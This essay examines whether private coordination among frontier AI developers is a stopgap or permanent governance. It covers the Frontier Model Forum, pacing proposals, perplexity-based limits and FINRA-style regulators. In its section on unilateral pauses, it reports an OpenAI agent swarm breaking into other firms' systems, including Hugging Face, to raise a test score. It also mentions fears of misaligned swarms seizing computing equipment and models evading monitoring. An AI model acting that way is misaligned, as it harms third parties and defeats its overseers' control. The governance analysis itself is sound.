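# Private Coordination Among Frontier AI Developers: Stopgap or Permanent Governance?

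## What private coordination among AI developers is

Private coordination among AI developers means that the companies building the most capable AI systems agree among themselves on safety rules, on what risk information to exchange, or on who may use a model, without a law requiring them to. Its present form dates from July 2023, when seven companies made public pledges at the White House and, five days later, four of them founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

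The US government presented the pledges as temporary. More than three years later, such arrangements have multiplied, and people disagree about whether they are a stopgap or are becoming permanent governance. A stopgap ends or hands its powers to a public authority once that authority can act. Permanent governance involves rule-making power with no end date and no planned transfer.

### The companies at the frontier

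Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that train them are called developers or labs. For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as one that outperforms, on common benchmarks or tests for dangerous capabilities, every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. Legislators wanted something easier to measure, so they chose the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a computer performs. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP in EU law and 10²⁶, ten times higher, in California and New York.

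Frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing power, according to Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, and few companies can afford to train them. Thomas, a Harvard law student, expects that a compulsory membership body for the whole field would have perhaps a dozen members, compared with more than 3,000 in the equivalent body for American stockbrokers. A group that small can agree on a rule that covers most of the frontier without waiting for anyone else. The companies also decide when to release a model and to whom, and much of what an outsider would need to know about its training and testing is a trade secret or know-how that only insiders have.

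That concentration may not last. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that regulating a few large labs and their very long training runs made sense when training determined what a model could do. Developers can now get more out of a model after training by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts, by building it into software that gives it tools and memory, or by compressing it to run on consumer hardware. According to Ansari, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts. If so, an agreement among the largest labs will cover a shrinking share of the field, as will a law based on training compute.

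### Four forms of coordination

Parallel voluntary pledges are the loosest form of private coordination. Several companies publish the same promises, and each decides how to carry them out. The White House pledges of July 2023 are the standard example. Leading AI companies signed a later pledge, the Joint Commitment, at the White House on 29 September 2026.

In an information-sharing forum, the companies keep their own rules and exchange what they learn about risks. If a member of the Frontier Model Forum finds a new jailbreak (a way to get past a model's safeguards), it can pass the method to its rivals so they can test their own models against it.

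Another form of coordination is shared access to a restricted model. A developer withholds a powerful model, or some of its abilities, from general use and admits selected outsiders on its own terms. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing are two such programs. The Forum's executive director told a US House subcommittee in June that both aim to help trusted security specialists find and fix software flaws sooner (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

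A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is an industry body that makes and enforces rules for its members. In its strong form, it operates under a government agency that can change those rules. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Every US brokerage firm must belong to FINRA, which can fine a firm or bar it from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a similar body for AI, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but without the government oversight (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

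In practice, these forms differ most in what happens to a participant that leaves or breaks the rules. A company that drops a pledge risks embarrassment and perhaps a charge of misleading the public, and a member that quits a forum loses the information its rivals would have shared. Restricted access carries a stronger penalty, because the developer can cut off anyone who breaks the terms. FINRA can go further and bar a broker from the trade entirely.

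### The pledges of July 2023

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris called the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to a meeting, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). On 21 July those four companies and Amazon, Meta and Inflection agreed to eight commitments.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) groups the companies' pledges under safety, security and trust. For safety, the companies promised red-teaming, in which insiders and outside experts attack a model to find dangerous behavior. The tests were to cover hacking, help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and a model's ability to copy itself. The companies also promised to work toward sharing information with one another and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts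 to get around safeguards. For security, they promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four pledges came under trust: watermarks or similar labels on AI-generated sound and images, public reports on what each major new model can and cannot do, research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

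The scope was narrower than this list suggests. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to models more powerful overall than any on the market in mid-2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The commitments were also a declared stopgap. The companies intended them to hold "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and when eight more companies signed that September, the White House called the pledges "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The commitments had no enforcer. O'Brien and Miller, reporting on the July announcement, pointed out that some of the pledges called for third-party oversight without detailing who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account.

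### The Frontier Model Forum

One of the eight pledges was to "establish or join a forum" for developing shared safety standards. The four companies from the May meeting did so within the week. *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), Anthropic's announcement of 26 July, lists four aims: safety research, best practices, sharing knowledge with policymakers and others outside the industry, and support for using AI on society's biggest problems. The Forum has since dropped the last aim. It now sets itself three mandates: best practices and standards, the science of safety and security, and information sharing. It concentrates on large-scale dangers such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

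The Frontier Model Forum has six members, which Meserole named to Congress in June 2026 as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All are American. Thomas, writing in April, counted Elon Musk's xAI as the only major frontier lab outside the Forum, but that count leaves out the Chinese developers. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, an applicant must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale, publicly acknowledge their risks, publish guidelines for managing those risks, and have a safety review that may delay or suspend a release. These conditions concern procedure, so an applicant need not show that its review has ever stopped a model.

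Members fund the Forum through fees and commit to supporting it for at least three years. It is legally a 501(c)(6) non-profit, the US tax category for trade associations, and representatives of its members sit on the operating board that oversees its executive director. It has allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations in AI security. On the day of the launch, Confino (2023) raised the possibility in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* that the Forum was the first true AI lobby. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not argue for specific measures. He still gave lawmakers advice about institutions, and it favors the Forum, which he runs. He advised them to strengthen existing information channels instead of creating new ones, arguing that trusted relationships work faster than institutions built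 from scratch.

The information sharing took a while to arrange. All the members signed an agreement on it only in March 2025, twenty months after the launch, following about a year of work with their experts and lawyers on its scope, which the Forum described in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page, the agreement covers three kinds of material:

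- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from);
- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and who may be behind them;
- capabilities of concern, such as skill at weapons development or hacking, or a model's ability to act on its own.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* confirmed that members had exchanged material of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used it to write guidance on requests that could serve either research or an attack. The Forum also planned to test sharing with frontier developers outside its membership. The update contains no figures and no example of a flaw that a company fixed because a rival reported it, so outsiders must take the value of the exchange largely on trust.

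Under private coordination, developers do not have to share anything with a government. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, describes how a developer might voluntarily, and perhaps informally, tell an agency about a new capability, with both sides agreeing on what is useful to share. The Forum distinguishes this from incident reporting, which typically runs one way, from industry to an authority, within a set period after something has gone wrong. According to Thomas, the Forum differs from a true self-regulatory organization (SRO) because it has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. It therefore has no legal power to fine a member or delay a release, and no power over companies that do not join.

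### Will it last, and should it?

People arguing about AI governance often mix predictions about whether private coordination will last with recommendations about whether it should, even though they can agree on one and disagree sharply on the other.

Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying, told Confino in 2023 that companies would always know more than regulators about how their systems work. But he said that only lawmakers can put a rule in place, and that they bear the burden of preventing undue influence. Thomas expects competition to keep pushing labs to cut back on safety as long as coordination is voluntary, and recommends that Congress make it permanent by turning the Forum into a compulsory SRO under a new federal agency. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the developers' request for an exemption from competition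 law a ruse, but still propose a structure for safety talks as a stopgap until the federal government takes the lead.

A forecast can also be made without a recommendation. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argues that Meta's arrival among the leaders has ended hopes of pacing, the deliberate slowing of development so that safeguards can catch up, because a coordinated effort fails once one party does not comply. Someone who strongly favors pacing could accept this argument and conclude that pacing requires a law. Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which commits its members to taking part in its work but not to any particular speed of development.

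### Four tests

How an arrangement is built is a better guide to whether it is a stopgap or permanent governance than what its founders say they hope for. The relevant features are whether it has an end date or an event that ends it, whether anyone has named a successor, and who can change the rules or revoke the whole arrangement. Control matters as much as timing, because a body that a public agency can overrule or close is easier to remove, even if it has no end date, than one whose members can extend its expiry date.

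The 2023 pledges are meant to last until regulations cover "substantially the same issues", but the text does not specify which country's regulations count or who decides whether they meet that test. The EU, California and New York have all since passed laws covering frontier models, so a signatory could argue either way about whether its pledges still apply.

The Forum has no trigger for ending its work. Its public description gives a founding date and a list of mandates, but no date or event at which the work would be finished. The three-year commitment sets a minimum for each member's support but doesn't limit how long the Forum can exist. The Forum also wouldn't dissolve if the pledge that prompted it lapsed, because the founders set it up as a separate body.

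The Forum names no successor either. The plans it published in February 2026 are all for growth, with more participants, more channels, and shared formats that would work alongside incident reporting. Under Thomas's proposal, the Forum would in effect succeed itself, with legal force, but its members have not committed to this.

The six companies control the rules through the operating board, within the limits of competition law. At FINRA, by contrast, the SEC requires a majority of directors to come from outside the industry. The difference matters to companies outside the Forum, such as the Canadian company Cohere. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accepts that AI needs guardrails. In a post quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he wrote that the dispute is about who drafts them, which companies have a say and "whose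 interests the rules are protecting".

The members could dissolve the Forum or stop funding it. It has no government license for an agency to revoke. Congress could legislate against it and competition authorities could take it to court, as they could with any trade association.

On all four counts, the Forum looks built to stay. Calling it permanent governance would still be a stretch, because it has so little power to govern. It publishes good practice and passes messages between companies, which remain free to ignore both. These answers would matter much more for a body that could bind its members.

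## The case for private coordination now: developers know more than regulators

The usual defense of private coordination is that developers learn what a new model can do before anyone else does, while lawmakers take years to respond. A developer that holds back alone falls behind its rivals, so on this view developers have to agree among themselves until governments can act.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this case in two essays from June and September 2026. Many others who make it also work for frontier AI developers, which is a reason to check each step of the argument but not to reject its conclusion.

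### What developers see first

A developer can test a model during training and use it internally before release, while outsiders depend largely on what the company tells them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, begins by acknowledging that the world cannot see what happens inside AI labs. The company proposed to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI agents working on its systems, and how it divides its computing power.

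Amodei acknowledged the limits of such reports in his September essay. Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he wrote. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) calls this the most telling line in the essay.

Developers can still know more than public authorities even after giving outsiders generous access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its broadest conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence behind them, so readers can check little of METR's reasoning. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".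 METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organizations remained uncertain how to interpret it.

In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei drew on two older ideas about regulation. One, which he credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. The other, the Collingridge dilemma, is that the effects of a technology are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected that AI might one day help make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but could not tell what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Laws written then could have created pointless paperwork and missed the main dangers.

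His evidence came from Anthropic's voluntary safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. He warned that with a fixed list of requirements, the ones that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks never make the list. A company can rewrite its policy much more easily than a legislature can amend a statute. This is a good argument for flexible rules but a weaker one for trusting developers' foresight, since the people with the best view of the technology misjudged which requirements would matter.

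### Why law arrives late

Congress can take several years to pass a law, and Amodei compared lawmakers to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He said AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code four years earlier and now wrote most of the software at the leading AI companies. He welcomed the policy moves of early 2026 but thought they were at least a year behind the technology.

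In *AI Cybersecurity Can't Wait for Washington*, Shane Tews (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, took the point further for cybersecurity, arguing that industry has to lead because threats change within hours. Her example was Anthropic's restricted-access program, Project Glasswing. Its partners had asked for strict confidentiality because they feared that their findings would give attackers a roadmap. By May 2026 Anthropic had decided that secrecy was the greater risk, and it changed the terms so that partners could share their findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public. Tews wrote that a federal agency in the same position would "still be drafting its comments when the comment period closed".

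She still wanted the government involved. She approved of its agreements with developers to test models before release, and wanted it to be a "fast-follow partner" that sets minimum standards, learns from industry's experience and keeps the market open to other companies. But her example only weakly supports agreements among developers, because it compares a hypothetical slow federal agency with one company that changed the terms of its own program and needed no rival's consent.

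Governments can also act quickly. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to comply with US export controls. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) put the suspension at twenty days. Fortune (2026) reported that officials then made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. It noted that they did this with few rules and little transparency. An executive branch can evidently stop a release within weeks. Writing rules that developers can read in advance takes much longer, and private coordination would have to supply those rules.

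### Why one company's restraint fails

Even a developer that sees a danger clearly may not act on it. Suppose two companies, A and B, have each finished a powerful model that needs several more months of safety work, and each can wait or release now. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Higher is better, and the numbers are illustrative.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
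| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 1 by waiting and 2 by releasing. A does better by releasing in either case, and so does B. Both therefore release and get 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the AI companies in July.

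A promise to wait changes the companies' payoffs only if there is a penalty for breaking it. If breaking the promise lowers a company's payoff by more than 1, waiting becomes its better choice whatever the other company does.

Repeated dealings can sustain a pact without a formal penalty. Suppose the companies face the same choice with every new model, and each delays release unless it has caught the other releasing early, after which it always releases early too. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a company gives the next round relative to this one. Keeping the pact brings 3 in every round, for a total of 3/(1 − δ). Breaking it brings 4 once and 2 in every later round, for a total of 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). The pact holds if δ is at least 1/2. If cheating stays hidden for *k* rounds, the cheat gets 4 in each of them, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/2. With three hidden rounds, δ has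 to be about 0.79 or more. So the pact is more fragile the longer a breach goes unnoticed. It is also fragile if a company believes the next model will decide the race, because it then cares little about later rounds.

A third company, C, may stay outside the pact. A company that waits while any other releases still gets 1, a lone releaser gets 4, and companies that release together get 2 each. If A and B wait while C releases, they get 1 each and C gets 4. A and B would have done better without the pact, because all three companies would then have released and got 2 each. C has no reason to join, because it would get only 3 by waiting with the others.

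A and B can improve on this by promising to wait only if C waits too. C then chooses between 3 and 2, and it joins if each company can see what the others are doing. Anthropic has taken roughly this position. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, it said it would expect to slow down or pause for a time if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did too.

The conditional promise fails if C sees the danger differently. A company that considers the extra safety work useless might value a world where everyone waits at only 1, and it would release no matter what the others offered. Forlini raised a similar worry about Meta. A penalty that would affect such a company has to come from outside the pact, most obviously from the law.

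*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four such arrangements, from loosest to strictest. In the first, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure when tests find dangerous capabilities. In the second, they agree in advance to pause under set conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all the developers pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues for more modest cooperation through joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources.

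The payoff table may overstate how much a company loses by waiting alone. Amodei has long argued for a "race to the top", in which good safety practice attracts talent and customers. He says Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and those companies soon take an interest in it. Such benefits would raise the lone waiter's payoff above the 1 in the table. If it rose above 2, waiting would be the better choice even when the rival had released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that a company that races to the front to raise others' standards also makes them race harder, and that he considers Anthropic's idea of the top woefully inadequate.

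OpenAI has also paused on its own. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of its agents broke into systems at other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. OpenAI paused again in September. One company can therefore hold back for a while, but OpenAI said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", the loss that the table describes.

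### Amodei's plan and the replies

In June, Amodei mainly asked for legislation. Anthropic had supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which he now thought were too weak. He proposed a system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. Qualified third parties would have to test every model above a set amount of training compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could bring on the other dangers sooner. The government could block a model that failed. The testers could be a public agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects.

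By September, Amodei also wanted the industry to slow down before such a law existed. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned swarm (one pursuing aims its makers never intended) could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

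He used "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done it. This would not require halting training. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about deception or loss of control from the weak models of the day. They can learn much more from current models, and he believed that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

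The plan has three steps, which he said need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators, outside testers with continuing and employee-like access, the means to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
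3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed to hosting the evaluators immediately, without waiting for rivals. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that they would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Amodei cited banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Critics doubt that evaluators can stay independent of a company that hosts them. But they matter to the argument because a pact in the repeated game depends on spotting a breach quickly, and Amodei called the evaluators the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable.

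He wrote that the second step would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult, and he asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that he ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but let each side keep its deterrent.

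Altman replied the same day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote. He called the evaluators a great idea and promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to ABC News, he also said that he welcomed a federal framework but that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Elon Musk posted, "Dario is right." Parekh reported that the head of Google DeepMind had also agreed by that night, whereas Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

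This speed is some evidence that a small group of developers can settle on a common practice much faster than a legislature can act. But Altman's concrete promise was to admit evaluators, which a company can do without delaying any model, so it does not yet show whether rivals will wait for one another.

In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments leading AI companies signed on 29 September, advocated similar steps across the industry. He also proposed that federal law require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators; set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement; and provide for pacing the frontier. Under his proposal, the law would mostly set minimum standards that states could exceed, and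 compliance would not shield a company from liability for harm. Anthropic said it had begun to follow parts of this framework voluntarily.

### OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit

Any agreement to slow AI development needs a way to measure its speed. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

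A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To score the model, a tester takes a text of *N* tokens that was not in its training data, notes the probability *p*ᵢ that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and computes the average loss:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

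Perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing randomly among four options. A perfect predictor would score 1. Lower scores are better, so a "limit" would be a score that developers agree not to go below.

Pachocki thinks perplexity matters so much because most of what a model can do comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict a vast body of text. Good prediction is mathematically equivalent to good compression, and he thinks other techniques mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. He published OpenAI's scores even though they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Under his plan, developers would commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor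 AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted this as company policy on 30 November. Downes (2026) quotes two principles from OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (superintelligence is AI well beyond human ability). The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The company argued that shared rules would keep cautious labs from falling behind, which is the same reasoning as in the payoff table.

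The proposal lacks most of what would make it binding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. In Downes's view, the whole text amounts to "saying there are no limits". That is too harsh, because OpenAI offered the document as a starting point for discussion. But in terms of the game, OpenAI has described the outcome in which everyone waits without yet supplying a penalty or a way to detect breaches.

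### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures. But he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model gets rewards for good results on tasks such as solving problems and writing code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the figures he used. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and let o3 through, although o3 was more capable.

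Developers could also game the score. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks changes to training could make a model's loss look worse at almost no cost and without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a model is trained never to use the letter Z and so gives zero probability to any token containing one. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text makes the perplexity infinite, even though the model may be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

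Kaplan's remaining worry was that a cap on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that a model's behavior drifts from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research.

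The two companies disagree less than their exchange might suggest. Pachocki had asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". According to Larsen and colleagues, he had also named four problems with perplexity scores: they are hard to compare across labs, they do not correspond to particular dangers, they miss progress made outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go. The two published curves already show the first problem. As Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, each lab uses its own data and units, so readers can compare the curves' shapes but not their heights.

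Still, the disagreement matters for the argument from knowledge, because two of the best-informed companies in the world looked at similar data and differed on what a limit should measure. Their expertise helped them narrow the options but did not settle which one to use. The choice also has commercial consequences, since any measure will bind some companies sooner than others, so an outsider cannot easily tell how much of a rival's objection is scientific.

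Outsiders also caught up quickly once they had the numbers. On 30 November, Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) noted that the score covers only pretraining and depends on how a model splits text into tokens. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored nearly the same on OpenAI's graph, despite almost three years of progress between them. Larsen and colleagues raised the gaming problem on 2 December, two days before Kaplan's reply. They also described an "overhang" in which researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, and a company that later broke it could use them all at once. They still favored the limit, as long as a reasonable third party judged compliance, and thought that such a party could fairly easily build a common test set. But the evidence about faulty training environments could only have come from inside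 a company.

### From knowing more to making the rules

Knowing about a danger does not give a company sufficient reason to prevent it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". In Karpf's view, every proposal in the plan would benefit Anthropic, and the company could revise any that got in its way. He notes that bank supervisors sit among a bank's employees because the government requires it, and doubts that the same monitoring would work without the threat of heavy fines.

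Defenders accept much of this. Amodei writes of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives, and proposes common limits and outside verification as the remedy. He also asked governments to require other developers to admit evaluators. And companies do sometimes accept a cost, as OpenAI did when it postponed its share sale while continuing its safety work. These points answer the charge of bad faith. They give less support to the idea that companies should choose the limits themselves, because the payoff table shows only that each company needs an outside constraint. A law could provide that constraint and also bind company C.

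Governments can also compel companies to hand over what they know. Amodei's June proposal would do this through mandatory testing and prompt incident reports. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment and used that right to keep secrets from competitors. Protecting those secrets is a reason to withhold the evidence from the public, but a government could require Anthropic to show the full version to a regulator bound to secrecy.

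A defender of private coordination can answer that a legal duty to disclose covers only what lawmakers thought to ask for. If Anthropic could not tell in 2023 which tests would matter, a legislature could hardly have listed them. Regulators also need staff who can interpret the figures, and the models may have changed by the time those staff are hired. This is the best reason for developers to coordinate in the meantime, but it supports sharing information and trying out standards more than it supports letting developers keep the final decision. The July open letter from AI company employees made a similar distinction. According to Fortune, the signatories said that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier AI development, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

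How long private coordination should last depends on which version of the argument one accepts. Amodei's main reason for holding back from binding rules was ignorance about the risks, and he now says the risks are clear enough to legislate. On his account, private coordination is a stopgap that a public authority is meant to replace. Tews's argument has no end point. If industry should lead because threats move faster than agencies, it should keep leading for as long as that remains true, and faster AI would strengthen its claim.

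## The case for a lasting private regulator

Tews wants industry to lead but does not describe an institution that would do so. Several lawyers, policy analysts and AI executives have proposed a private regulator with its own staff and rules, and most of them expect it to last.

Supporters of a lasting private regulator disagree about whether government should supervise it. An unsupervised body answers only to its board, its funders and the law that applies to any association. A supervised one could also run for decades, but the public can correct it without first passing a law.

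### How FINRA works

Most of the proposals borrow from FINRA. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA is a private non-profit, funded by its members' fees, that licenses securities professionals, monitors each day's trading for manipulation and resolves disputes. Thomas puts its budget at $1.3 billion, almost as much as the SEC's.

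Firms and their registered representatives must both be members of FINRA, and there is no rival regulator to join instead. Companies listing their shares have more freedom, because they can choose between exchanges such as Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange, which are also SROs and have different rules. Since every broker belongs to FINRA, its rules govern at least one side of nearly every securities trade in the country.

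FINRA writes those rules itself, on matters such as how firms supervise employees, keep records and treat customers. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it. The public then has 60 days to comment, during which the SEC can reverse the change. A full rewrite of a rule needs public comment and SEC approval first, which often takes a few months.

FINRA's staff examine members' operations and investigate suspected violations. They can fine a firm, order it to compensate its customers, suspend it, or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

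The SEC's power to overrule FINRA also has a constitutional purpose. The private nondelegation doctrine limits how far Congress can hand government power to private parties. Thomas would therefore give a public agency the final say over an AI regulator's rules and penalties.

Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favoring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labeled none, while SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought qualified. SLCG advises firms that sue over securities, so it may be quick to find fault, but it is still surprising that FINRA labeled none.

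Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. A firm that cares only about money will obey a rule if compliance costs less than the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If compliance costs $50 million a year and the regulator catches one violation in five, the fine has to exceed $250 million. Suspending a model may deter an AI developer rushing to release it better than a fine would, because the loss grows with the value of the release.

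### Who writes the rules and who can overrule them

Thomas's own plan is the closest to FINRA. Congress would set thresholds for measures such as computing power, revenue and research spending, and require every AI company above them to join. Each member would get a seat on the board, alongside independent directors whom the supervising agency approves. Safety researchers on loan from the labs would help write the audit rules.

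In his example, a model scores above a set threshold on a biological risk test. Its developer would have to run more tests and submit the results before release. If the results were inadequate, it would have to add safeguards or hold the model back. If it released the model without finishing the process, the SRO could suspend the model and impose a fine with the force of federal law. The agency could sue if the SRO failed to act. Such a penalty would also apply to company C in the earlier example, which gained by staying out of its rivals' pact.

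All this requires an act of Congress. Thomas thinks one is possible because AI companies and safety advocates need each other's support. Companies that want a single national rulebook need the votes of safety advocates to override state laws, and safety advocates cannot get binding rules if industry blocks every bill.

The policy analyst Dean Ball proposes making membership optional and rewarding it. Government would authorize and oversee private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models. Several bodies could compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

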